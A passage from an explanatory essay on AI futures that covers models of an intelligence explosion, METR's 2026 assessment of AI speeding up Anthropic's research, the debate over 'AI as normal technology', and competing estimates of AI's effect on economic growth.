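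In Tadepalli's model, an explosion requires fast progress in both AI's efficiency and its capability. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that only people can do eventually limit progress. If only capability improves, a company has to spread the same chips over more and more tasks.

Tadepalli's equations also limit how far research effort could rise if AI had unlimited computing power but people still had to do some of the tasks. If AI automates a share *s* of the tasks, research effort can reach at most 1/(1 − *s*)^2.56 times what people could do alone. The exponent depends on Tadepalli's estimate of how well progress on one task can make up for a lack of progress on another.

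| Share of research tasks that AI can do | Most that research effort could rise |
|---|---|
| 26% | 2.2 times |
| 50% | 5.9 times |
| 90% | About 370 times |

AI might do half of all research tasks without dramatically accelerating progress, because most of the gains come later, as it takes over more of the remaining tasks. If people always had to do the last 10% of tasks, AI progress couldn't accelerate forever, but research effort could still rise several hundredfold before it reached the limit.

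Deciding what to work on may be one of the tasks that humans keep longest. In recent tests, METR found little value in the AI evaluations that models designed. But Chan and colleagues report that in some situations AI now predicts better than human experts which research ideas will work. They also describe an automated system that came up with ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review, although only at a conference workshop, where standards can be lower. However, GPT-6 fails at some debugging problems from OpenAI's research that experienced staff can solve in hours or days. AI seems to be acquiring good research judgment unevenly, and these examples are too few to show how quickly.

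Tadepalli then estimated both kinds of progress from recent data, using METR's time horizons to measure capability. As with *r* in the simple model, a return above 1 means that the gains from research outpace its rising difficulty. The central estimate was 3.45 for capability but only 1.07 for efficiency, and both 95% ranges extended well below 1. An explosion occurred in 49% of all simulations, in none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress, and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

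The 49% mainly reflects uncertainty about how fast AI is becoming more efficient, since published estimates differ by a factor of ten. The model also leaves out the limits set by the computing power needed for experiments and training, and including them would lower the figure.

### How fast could it go?

If the doublings kept getting shorter, they would eventually take less time than building a new model. Training runs at the leading companies can take three months or more. In the example with a λ of 0.6, each doubling would take less than three months once the software was about 1,000 times better.

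Ord uses "generation time" to mean the time it takes to go once around the feedback loop. He shows that no matter how much AI improves in each generation, it can't improve without limit by a particular date unless the generation time shrinks towards zero. A fixed generation time therefore rules out the kind of runaway that the simple model produces when λ is larger than β.

But progress can accelerate for a long time without that kind of runaway. Suppose each generation takes six months and brings twice as many doublings as the one before. The first four generations bring one, two, four and eight doublings, so after two years the software is about 33,000 times better. Ord points out that the usual equations can't produce this kind of growth, which is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite. The difference between this growth and a runaway would hardly matter to anyone trying to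 prepare.

Companies could also shorten the generation time by continuing to improve an existing model after its main training run, or by using better software to speed up training. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either approach could go.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Until this autumn, outsiders had little evidence from inside a leading company about whether AI was speeding up AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gave the most striking public figure, reporting that the company's engineers were each producing eight times as much code per day as in earlier years. Anthropic warned that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that the increase would still imply that researchers were getting more than twice as much done if the code was as good and as concise as before, though some of his colleagues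 disagreed.

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, a METR team equal to about two and a half full-time staff then examined Anthropic's internal benchmark scores, computing power, staffing and use of AI, and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR estimated that Anthropic improved its models about twice as fast in the past year as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the results in detail.

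METR tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the current acceleration. If that is right, progress without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models wasn't the cause, but thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025. It also found that AI working alone can't yet produce major advances in the core work of training a model, although researchers reported "signs of life".

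These conclusions are hard to check because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. METR quotes Anthropic's stated reason, which was that the information "could accelerate other AI developers". That is plausible, since details of how AI speeds up research would help a competitor. But the redacted material includes METR's estimates of algorithmic progress and its analysis of bottlenecks, which outsiders would need to judge whether an explosion is likely. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but readers cannot check this for themselves.

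There are some reasons to trust it. Anthropic didn't pay METR, apart from providing free use of its models, and METR disclosed several facts that reflect badly on the process. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and improving its models. METR acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised a company's redactions.

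In May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but found the company's evidence inadequate, partly because it relied on a small staff survey with poorly framed questions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published with the November assessment, METR agreed that the risk from Anthropic's July models was low but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

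### Is the faster pace real?

The main published evidence for the doubling is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

A single model can strongly affect such estimates. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* describes a jump of about eight points between Claude Opus 4.6 in February and Claude Mythos Preview in April, a gain that had previously taken Anthropic about six months. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) concedes that the public models' scores alone could reflect one jump at Mythos with no change in the underlying rate. He argues that the unreleased models rule this out because their scores continue the faster trend.

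Anthropic might also have started training its models more heavily on the kinds of tasks in the index, which would make scores rise faster than general ability. When METR included models from all developers, it found progress only 1.4 times as fast as before. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' ability, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, which would make its scores the better guide. The published data don't show which is right. Claude's large gains on freelance projects suggest its progress isn't confined to the index, but they don't show how much of it came from AI doing research.

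Progress can also speed up for reasons unrelated to automated research. Epoch AI links an earlier acceleration to reasoning models, which arrived in 2024 and work through a problem step by step before answering. People developed that method, and it sped up progress across the industry. Most of METR's comparison period came after those models appeared, so the doubling is measured against an already faster trend. But another such method could look much like automated research on a chart of benchmark scores. METR's main reasons for crediting AI instead are in the redacted material.

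The result surprised some researchers who already took the possibility seriously. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The low end of METR's range would fit his forecast.

### From a doubled pace to an explosion

AI could double a company's rate of progress without causing an intelligence explosion. If AI gave researchers a fixed boost, progress would settle at a faster but steady rate. For an explosion, each improvement in AI must increase the boost enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of research. *The economics of recursive self-improvement*, a paper by Tom Cunningham, Parker Whitfill and colleagues that METR highlighted in July, defines acceleration as self-sustaining when AI can keep speeding up its own progress without any growth in human labour or computing power. Chan and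 colleagues take the paper to mean that AI hasn't reached this point but is probably getting close.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic may be closer than a doubling suggests. She didn't take part in METR's assessment and was giving a personal view. Her argument is that AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers by far more than a factor of two for overall progress to double, and she works backwards to estimate by how much:

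- Overall progress comes from better algorithms and from more training compute. AI has sped up only the algorithms, so they must be improving about two to three times as fast as before.
- Better algorithms come from researchers' work and from experiments. If the two matter equally, researchers must be working four to nine times as fast, the square of the previous figure.
- Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months of it, keeping up the pace might take researchers who work about ten times as fast.

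Cotra compares this to a time warp in which Anthropic's researchers live through ten days for each day outside. She adds that staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times. When Anthropic suggested a fourfold speed-up in April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called it very unlikely on a similar definition. Anthropic's models have improved since then, but METR's criticism of the earlier survey is a reason to be cautious about staff estimates of their own productivity.

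Her estimate depends heavily on how much experiments matter. If researchers' work accounted for two thirds of algorithmic progress instead of half, the four-to-nine range would become about three to five. A tenfold speed-up also fits poorly with Tadepalli's model. Anthropic reported that by August AI was completing 26% of the company's research and development work with only high-level supervision. If AI could do that 26% but gave no help with the rest, research effort could be at most 2.2 times what people would manage alone. AI clearly does help with much of the rest, but it would have to help a great deal to reach Cotra's figure.

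Cotra points out that if the acceleration simply continued, superintelligence would arrive within a year. Mowshowitz extrapolates similarly and thinks full recursive self-improvement could arrive in 2027. Both forecasts depend on the speed-up continuing to compound. On Cotra's own assumptions, doubling the pace of progress again would require researchers to work several times faster still, and the required speed-up would grow as ideas got harder to find. Without more experiments, it would also become harder to speed researchers up that much. If researchers work ten times faster but progress only doubles, that is evidence that AI has become a powerful research tool, but also that bottlenecks greatly limit its effect.

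METR's assessment makes an explosion seem more likely than it did a year ago, because AI is probably already having a large effect on the speed of AI research at one leading company. The assessment doesn't show that *r* is above 1. Chan and colleagues say that estimating *r* properly would require knowing how companies divide their research spending between staff and computing power, both for experiments and for running automated researchers. They want governments to consider requiring companies to report such figures, because some companies now publish a few voluntarily and choose which ones.

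## Will AI spread slowly, as electricity and the internet did?

An AI company can use a better model in its own research almost immediately. Hospitals, law firms and factories take far longer to change how they work, and most of AI's effects on the wider world depend on them. In "AI as Normal Technology" (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor base the best-known case for slow change on this difference. They expect AI's large economic and social effects to take decades.

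Adoption figures since then mostly fit their view, because many people now use AI but few use it for much of their work. The view is less likely to hold for AI that could do a whole job without supervision, as Narayanan and Kapoor partly concede.

### What "normal" means

The title *AI as Normal Technology* misleads people who haven't read the essay, because Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. In a keynote to machine-learning researchers, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) put AI on the scale of the industrial revolution, so he expects transformative AI by the usual definition. But he and Kapoor reject the idea that the transformation could follow within a few years of a laboratory breakthrough.

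*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) expects AI's effects to come slowly even if AI keeps improving quickly. It doesn't predict that progress will stall, so it describes as strange the surge of interest in the original essay after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people. For the same reason, it argues that a new breakthrough, even the solution of a famous mathematical problem, would be no evidence against the thesis. To test the thesis, one has to look at how people use AI.

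Narayanan and Kapoor are also cautious about predicting AI's effects. They point out that chatbot companions surprised most observers, while the AI manipulation of elections that many people predicted hasn't materialised. They present slow change as the median outcome, give no probabilities, and leave military AI out of the analysis.

### From method to everyday use

The essay distinguishes between the invention of new methods such as large language models, the applications that companies build with them, and adoption. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk for the World Bank, Narayanan split adoption into two stages, because a person can start using a tool much sooner than an organisation can reorganise around it.

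| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
| Application | An AI code editor | Trials with professionals | AI becomes capable before it becomes reliable |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Safety, and the time it takes to learn |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic statistics | Reorganising firms, changing laws and norms |

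Narayanan's team at Princeton measured the gap between capability and reliability. An agent with a 70% success rate might always succeed at the same 70% of tasks, so a company can hand those over and keep the rest. Or it might fail unpredictably 30% of the time on any task, so someone has to check everything. None of the agent benchmarks the team examined distinguish between these cases. METR's results for GPT-5 suggest that real agents are a mixture. Across roughly two years of models from three leading companies, success rates rose sharply, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

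Where mistakes can hurt people, adoption is slower still. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier compiled about 50 uses of software that predicts how individuals will behave or fare, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. Complex models are harder to check. For example, a sepsis prediction tool from the software company Epic seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. It had learned partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, information that isn't available when a tool is supposed to give the first warning.

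Some applications improve only through use, so caution about using them also slows their improvement. The program AlphaZero could teach itself chess in a few hours by playing against itself, because lost games do no harm. Driverless cars improve through a similar loop, in which better software lets them drive in harder conditions and collect better data. But companies could expand those conditions only a little each round, and the process took over two decades. Office work poses a similar problem, because an AI may have to learn each firm's unwritten knowledge separately.

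The work that AI doesn't speed up also limits how much it can raise output. Narayanan divides software engineering into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering software that engineers understand well enough to take responsibility for. He estimates that writing the code is about a third of the work. If AI made that third ten times as fast and changed nothing else, a job that took one day would take 2/3 + 1/30, or 0.7 days, and an engineer's output would rise by 43%. Even instant coding would raise it by only 50%. A firm that wants a larger gain has to change the other two thirds, which Narayanan thinks are growing because AI produces so much code to specify and check.

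### Forty years to electrify the factory

Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical case comes from the economist Paul David. Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in New York in 1882, and almost 40 years passed before electricity had much effect on productivity statistics. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), David reports that electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899. Their share took roughly two more decades to reach half.

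In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned overhead shafts, and belts carried power from the shafts to the machines. Owners who first switched to electricity often replaced the engine with a big electric motor and kept the shafts and belts, which saved them little. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange machines in the order of the work, instead of wherever the shafts ran, and build production lines. This required new buildings and new ways of supervising the work. Firms also had to give workers more autonomy, and to hire and train them differently. Nobody knew the best arrangement in advance, so industries found it by experiment.

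If AI took as long, counting from the launch of ChatGPT, its gains would appear around 2062. Narayanan is less pessimistic. In Seoul he suggested that removing the barriers to AI might take "a couple of decades", though he also said that the last stage, in which organisations adapt, had hardly begun.

The comparison probably overstates the delay for office work. It took much of the 40 years just to get motors installed, because factory owners had steam engines that still ran and new buildings were expensive. AI reaches firms through computers and internet connections they already have. This removes most of the physical delay, but firms still have to redesign their work, which also took factories many years. Where AI needs robots or new buildings, electricity's pace is a better guide.

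### Wide use, but shallow

A popular chart shows ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in about two months, faster than Facebook or Netflix. Narayanan and Kapoor reply in their guide that ChatGPT took about another year to gain the next 100 million, and that two months is too short for anyone to have reorganised their work. They also report that nearly a year after OpenAI released its reasoning models, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users were using them on any given day.

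Surveys of how people use AI at work are more informative. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming have run several in the US. The first two rows below draw on their papers *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024) and *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (2025), and on their quarterly tracker, whose latest results Dror Poleg summarises. The last row starts with an estimate that Narayanan and Kapoor cite and ends with the figure Todd used to score his forecast, so the change is only a rough guide.

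| In the US | 2024 | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Adults under 65 who use generative AI | 45% | 55% (2025) |
| Workers who used it for work in the past week | 27% | Nearly 40% (spring 2026) |
| Share of work done with AI's help | 0.5% to 3.5% | 5.7% (end of 2025) |

The share of people who use AI is about seven times the share of all work done with it. The 2024 estimate implies that AI makes people about 25% more productive in the work it helps with. If AI helps with 5.7% of all work, that gain would raise total output per hour by about 1.4%. The FRED Blog reports that AI use, hours of assisted work and time saved are all rising steadily.

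*What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) finds that in more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI. But according to a St. Louis Fed column on the same research, at least half of workers use it in only 40% of occupations, and for fewer than 3% of tasks. People who do similar work also differ widely in how much they use AI, and measures of which jobs it could help with explain only about half of the variation between workers. If AI's abilities were the main limit on its use, people with the same tasks should use it about equally.

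Employers seem to affect adoption too. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) found large differences in AI adoption between the US and Europe and among European countries, closely linked to how firms manage their staff and whether they encourage them to use AI. The link could run both ways, since firms that gain most from AI have the most reason to encourage it. Still, one would expect this pattern if organisations were the bottleneck. In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, a talk to historians, Lee Vinsel (2026) called the spread of AI so far "totally normal, and boring even". He argued that most people wait until others have shown them that a new tool is useful.

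### Doctors, driverless cars and translators

How widely doctors have adopted AI depends heavily on what counts as use. Most American doctors told the American Medical Association that they use AI, but that includes transcribing dictated notes. About 12% said in 2024 that they asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% a year earlier. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* cites a different study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. The paper comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, and one of the group's members, a doctor in the San Francisco area, says the higher figure matches what he sees. These surveys are too old to describe 2026, and they cover doctors who consult AI and then decide for themselves. Narayanan points out that new treatments face a slower step, clinical trials, which can take 10 to 15 years and require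 thousands of patients.

Driverless cars made slow progress for two decades but are now spreading. By November 2026, Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week, *Fortune* reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). The same month, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several drove into a closed construction zone, and the company paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. Caution has slowed the whole industry, but it has also been a commercial advantage. Narayanan and Kapoor noted in 2025 that Waymo had overtaken Cruise, a more aggressive rival that lost its licence.

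Narayanan's evidence from employment is less consistent. In Seoul he said the number of translators had stayed roughly stable, although AI had been nearly as good as people at translation for almost a decade. A year earlier, he and Kapoor had named translators among the few occupations with substantial job losses. Radiology supports his case better, because employment has grown since Hinton's warning even though radiologists have adopted AI enthusiastically.

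### Why the AI Futures Project expects faster change

The AI Futures Project thinks that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious users of AI, and that the boldest users determine how fast it spreads. A hospital that wanted a sepsis tool had to hold meetings, pay millions of dollars and train its staff, but a doctor can just ask a chatbot about a treatment plan. AI that understands ordinary language fits into existing work much as an assistant does, so it can spread without institutions deciding to adopt it. Hours of use may also understate its influence. An official could get a national tariff policy from a chatbot in a single session, as some journalists suspected the Trump administration had done in 2025, though the government denied it.

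Individual use of this kind explains why AI has spread so widely, but it doesn't remove the need to reorganise. For example, a lawyer who drafts faster still has to wait for the court. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor add that earlier technologies have already sped up much of the work AI does well, and that in competitive fields such as law, both sides may simply produce more.

The project's second argument is that AI's most important users can adopt it without waiting for others. In its scenario, AI companies, governments and armed forces matter far more than the average firm. The argument has held up well for AI companies, which know the technology best and face little regulation. Anthropic's agents already work more hours than its employees, while most American workers use AI for little or none of their work. New firms might have a similar advantage over old ones, because a company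 that starts with AI has no earlier way of working to replace.

Narayanan argues that companies owned and run by AI would be a disaster for democracy and human dignity however well the AI behaved, so people should prevent them. That is a reason to pass laws against such companies, but it doesn't show that nobody will create them.

AI might also speed up its own adoption. The AI Futures Project expects it to help convert factories and, once it is superintelligent, to influence bureaucracies to cut red tape. How much this helps depends on the barrier. AI can write the code that connects it to a firm's old systems, teach employees how to use it and prepare documents for a regulator, but it can't shorten the five years it takes to learn whether a patient survives that long. Some barriers persist even when everyone understands the problem. American air traffic control still runs on technology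 from the middle of the last century, despite the obvious cost, and the obstacle might not be the lack of a cleverer plan for replacing it.

### AI that could work alone

The comparison with electricity would be much weaker if AI could learn a job, notice its own mistakes and deal with colleagues as a good employee does. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with a motor until they rebuilt the factory, but a firm can hire a capable person without rebuilding anything.

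Narayanan and Kapoor accept a version of this. In November 2025, they and three of the *AI 2027* authors published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. It defines "strong AGI" as AI that learns, adapts, works independently and coordinates at least as well as the best people. Both sides agree that AI is a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that the normal-technology view would have failed if companies developed and deployed strong AGI within a decade.

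The two camps disagree mainly about whether such AI can arrive that soon. Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can build it in a laboratory, because AI would have to learn from long experience in the real world. The AI Futures Project replies that a teenager learns to drive in a few months of occasional practice, so the need for vast experience is a weakness of current AI that better methods could fix. The example isn't clear-cut, because the teenager has already spent sixteen years learning how objects and people move, but it does show that learning to drive needn't take two decades of test drives.

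Claims that AI already works alone need checking. In May 2026 Google announced that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt, for about $900. In *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) pointed out that the prompt was thousands of lines long and that Google had released neither the prompt nor the code. They still counted the project as further evidence that agents can work for very long periods without getting stuck. People seem to have put much of the effort into specifying the task, the part of the work Narayanan expects to grow.

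Slow adoption also does not protect against misuse. In a post that same week, Kapoor wrote that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for any organisation to adopt AI. He and Narayanan address misuse with separate arguments about defence and resilience, so a reader can accept their account of the economy and still worry about cyberattacks.

### Evidence that could separate the two views

Before writing the joint statement, members of both camps spent two days at a workshop looking for near-term predictions on which they strongly disagreed, but found none. Both sides expected the world in early 2029 to look basically as it did in 2025. Both thought AI might beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, and neither would be much surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight in 2029. A few years without major change, or with more record benchmark scores, should therefore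 change few minds.

The share of work done with AI's help would be a more useful measure. If it rises by two percentage points a year from 5.7%, it will reach about 14% by the end of 2029, but if it doubles every year, it will reach about 91%. The figures since 2024 are too rough to rule out either path. Reliability is also worth measuring, because Narayanan's explanation for slow adoption would weaken if agents became dependable and employers found little need to reorganise before using them. It would also weaken if regulators in many places began letting AI make medical or legal decisions alone at about the same time, or if young firms with few employees quickly took customers from established ones. His explanation would gain support if agents became reliable but their use in established firms hardly grew.

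In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI wouldn't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections. That prediction now looks less secure, because AI has since probably matched skilled forecasters on ForecastBench, though many of the questions there aren't about politics. If AI took a clear lead on political questions, the prediction would be wrong. That would weaken their claim that people already forecast nearly as well as is possible, but it would count less against their claim that adoption takes decades.

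Recursive self-improvement would be a harder test of the comparison with electricity. Narayanan and Kapoor admit in a footnote to their guide that they are more likely to be wrong if it happens, though they expect bottlenecks outside the laboratory to remain even then. Suppose an AI company automated nearly all of its research in 2028. If most hospitals, schools and law firms still worked much as they do now in 2032, that would be strong evidence that the bottlenecks are outside the laboratory. If AI were running many of them with little human help by then, the comparison would have failed.

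## How much could AI raise economic growth?

Estimates of how much AI could add to economic growth differ by a factor of several hundred. At the low end, the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu calculates that AI will add about 0.07 percentage points a year for a decade. At the high end, Tom Davidson, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu describe economies growing 30% a year. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) puts the gap between such forecasts at nearly a quadrillion dollars by 2035.

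The low estimates are mostly based on how much current AI will save on work that firms already do. The high ones assume that machines can do almost all work, including research. That explains much of the gap, but many economists expect modest growth even if AI becomes extremely capable, because they think the work that still needs people will limit how fast the economy can grow. AI's measured effects on output and jobs are small so far, which is consistent with both modest and rapid future growth.

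Several estimates lie in between. The Forecasting Research Institute's working paper reviews figures from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a team at the OECD, the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, and Anton Korinek, who studies economies with AGI. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists others, including one from Goldman Sachs. Many of the lower figures refer to total factor productivity, which is how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital.

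| Estimate | Effect on growth | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.07 points a year | Total factor productivity |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model | About 0.15 points a year to 2035 | Output |
| OECD team | 0.25 to 0.6 points a year | Total factor productivity |
| Aghion and Bunel | 0.5 to 1.3 points a year | Total factor productivity |
| Goldman Sachs | 1.5 points a year | Growth above the usual rate |
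| Korinek | Growth above 18% a year | Productivity after AGI |
| Davidson; Erdil and Besiroglu | Growth of about 30% a year | Output once AI can replace human labour |

### Acemoglu's calculation

If an activity makes up 10% of an economy's costs and becomes 5% cheaper, the economy saves about half a per cent of its costs and can produce roughly that much more. Acemoglu applied this rule to AI in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), using four inputs:

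- AI could affect about 20% of all work, measured by its value.
- Firms would find it profitable to use AI for about 23% of that work within ten years. That is 4.6% of all work.
- In experiments with writing and customer support, AI saved an average of 27% of labour costs.
- Labour makes up about 57% of the cost of the affected work, so its total cost would fall by about 15%.

Multiplying 4.6% by 15% gives a gain of about 0.7% over ten years, or 0.07 percentage points a year. Acemoglu argued that this was too high, because the experiments covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn and later gains would have to come from harder ones. His adjusted figure, which *Socio-Economic Model of AI Agents* (2025) cites, is under 0.53% for the decade.

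The method is reasonable for small changes, but the inputs are old. The 23% came from a study of computer vision, and the experiments used AI from 2023 or earlier. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) repeats the calculation with newer results from consulting, data analysis and management tasks. People using AI were 1.81 times as productive as people without it, and each year of model progress cut task time by 8%. The paper estimates a gain of about 20% over ten years, nearly 30 times Acemoglu's estimate, assuming AI is cheap enough to use wherever it can help.

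That result is probably too high. By the paper's numbers, halfway through the decade a task would take 36% as long with AI as without it, so a firm would save 64% of the labour cost. If AI affects a fifth of all work and labour is 57% of its cost, the economy gains about 7%. Reaching 20% requires treating the 175% rise in output per hour as a cost saving. But 7% is still ten times the figure Acemoglu got with the same method.

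This method cannot predict explosive growth, whatever cost saving it assumes, because it fixes the list of tasks in advance and ignores AI's effect on research. Even if AI did a fifth of all work with no labour, the gain would be only about 11%. Aghion and Bunel point out that the gains are likely to be temporary unless AI also produces new ideas. Acemoglu told the Clark Center, in *AI and Growth*, that there was "huge uncertainty" and that future capabilities could be much better, but that complex organisations would take time to adopt them. His figure is best read as an estimate for 2023-level AI spreading at an ordinary pace.

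### When machines do the work and the research

In an ordinary economy, a shortage of workers limits how much investment can raise output. Doubling the machines and buildings without adding people raises output by only about a third. Doubling the workforce as well would double output, but firms can't produce more people. If AI and robots could do everything that workers do, firms could add labor by building more machines, and the shortage would disappear.

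Growth would then depend on how quickly the machines could pay for more machines:

*g* = *s* × *a* − *d*

Here *g* is the growth rate, *s* is the share of output that goes into new machines, *a* is how much a dollar's worth of machines produces in a year, and *d* is the share of machines that wears out each year. Suppose the economy puts a quarter of its output into new machines, a dollar's worth of machines produces two dollars of output a year, and a fifth of the machines wear out each year. Growth is then 0.25 × 2 − 0.2, or 30% a year.

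The result depends heavily on *a*. In the US today, a dollar of capital produces only about 33 cents of output a year, partly because so much capital is in long-lived buildings. With that figure, and 5% of capital wearing out each year, the same formula gives growth of about 3%. For 30% growth, machines would therefore have to both replace workers and be cheap compared with what they produce. A $50,000 server that did $100,000 of office work a year would be cheap enough, but a power station or a mine might not be.

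Research could raise *a*. If new ideas doubled the output from each dollar of machines, from two dollars to four, growth in the example would rise from 30% to 80%. A larger economy can also run more automated researchers, who find more ideas. This resembles the feedback in AI software, but it works through the whole economy, so it is delayed by the time it takes to build factories and power plants.

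Davidson made this argument in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), a report for the funder Open Philanthropy that set the threshold for explosive growth at 30% a year. He wrote that growth sped up for thousands of years because a richer world could feed more people, who had more ideas. This feedback loop ended when families in richer countries began having fewer children. AI could restore it, because a richer economy could again add researchers.

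Erdil and Besiroglu's *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, one of the main statements of the high view, reviews the arguments for and against. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that they gave roughly even odds of explosive growth, or 30% a year, by 2100 if someone develops AI that can broadly replace human labour. They thought regulation, physical limits or alignment failures might prevent it.

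### How weak links limit output

The economist Charles Jones doubts that growth would speed up so quickly, although he thinks AI will probably be the most transformative technology of the modern era. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) compares production to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. In 1986 the failure of a rubber seal destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, and improving the rest of the shuttle would not have saved it. Likewise, a computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but someone still has to decide which matrix to invert.

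Economists describe how easily one kind of work can replace another with a number called the elasticity of substitution. If it is 0.5 and machine work becomes 10% cheaper relative to human work, firms use only about 5% more of it relative to human work. At this elasticity, output is:

*Y* = 1 / (*w* / *H* + (1 − *w*) / *M*)

Here *H* is the amount of human work, *M* the amount of machine work, and *w* the weight of the work that people still do. *Y*, *H* and *M* all start at 1. As *M* grows without limit, the second term shrinks toward zero and output approaches *H* / *w*.

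| Increase in machine work | Output if half the weight stays with people | Output if a tenth stays with people |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 10 times | 1.8 times | 5.3 times |
| 100 times | 2.0 times | 9.2 times |
| Unlimited | 2 times | 10 times |

If half the weight stays with people, unlimited automation only doubles output, and most of that gain comes from the first tenfold increase in machine work. By the same formula, an unlimited amount of software would raise US output by only about 2%, because software is about 2% of that output.

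Weak links limit the level of output, which rules out endless explosive growth, but growth can still be very fast on the way to that limit. If AI can take over nine tenths of the work, output could rise tenfold. Spread over 50 years, that rise would add less than 5% a year. If it took ten years, the economy would grow by about 26% a year, close to the explosive rate, before slowing again.

The example also keeps the amount of human work in the remaining tasks fixed. If everyone whose work AI took over moved to those tasks and did them equally well, output would rise fourfold in the first case and a hundredfold in the second. Only some would manage the move, since a translator, for example, can't quickly become a surgeon.

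The result is even more sensitive to the elasticity. If half the weight stays with people and machine work increases a hundredfold, output doubles at an elasticity of 0.5, rises tenfold at 1, and rises thirtyfold at 2. At an elasticity of 1 or more, output has no upper limit, because enough machine work can make up for any shortage of human work.

Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026) divided production in major US sectors into tasks and found that, on a given task, machines' productivity had grown at least three percentage points a year faster than people's. Automation therefore helped mainly by moving tasks from slowly improving people to quickly improving machines. It accounts for around half of past growth, according to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk by Jones and Tonetti.

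The best evidence offered that weak links limit growth comes from computers. A desktop computer has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, yet US growth has stayed near 2% a year. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) asks whether someone in 1970 who knew how cheap computing would become would have predicted so little change. That is a good question for people who infer GDP growth from AI progress. But computers left people to do nearly all the judging, writing and planning, and those are the weak links that advanced AI would replace.

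Jones accepts that growth could accelerate if AI automated the vast majority of weak links. The dispute is about how soon that could happen, and the results of his model vary widely with the pace of automation. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, cites a projection from Jones and Tonetti's paper that output will be only 4% higher by 2040 (about 0.3 percentage points of extra growth a year), with a growth explosion perhaps detectable after 2100. In Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, "Moore's Law Everywhere", growth reaches 13% a year by 2040.

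Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues that even this is too slow. It predicts growth of at least 30% by then because it expects automation to come earlier than Jones does. Past data can't settle the disagreement, because the share of work that stays with people depends on what future AI can do, and nobody has observed the elasticity of substitution between people and machines that can do almost everything.

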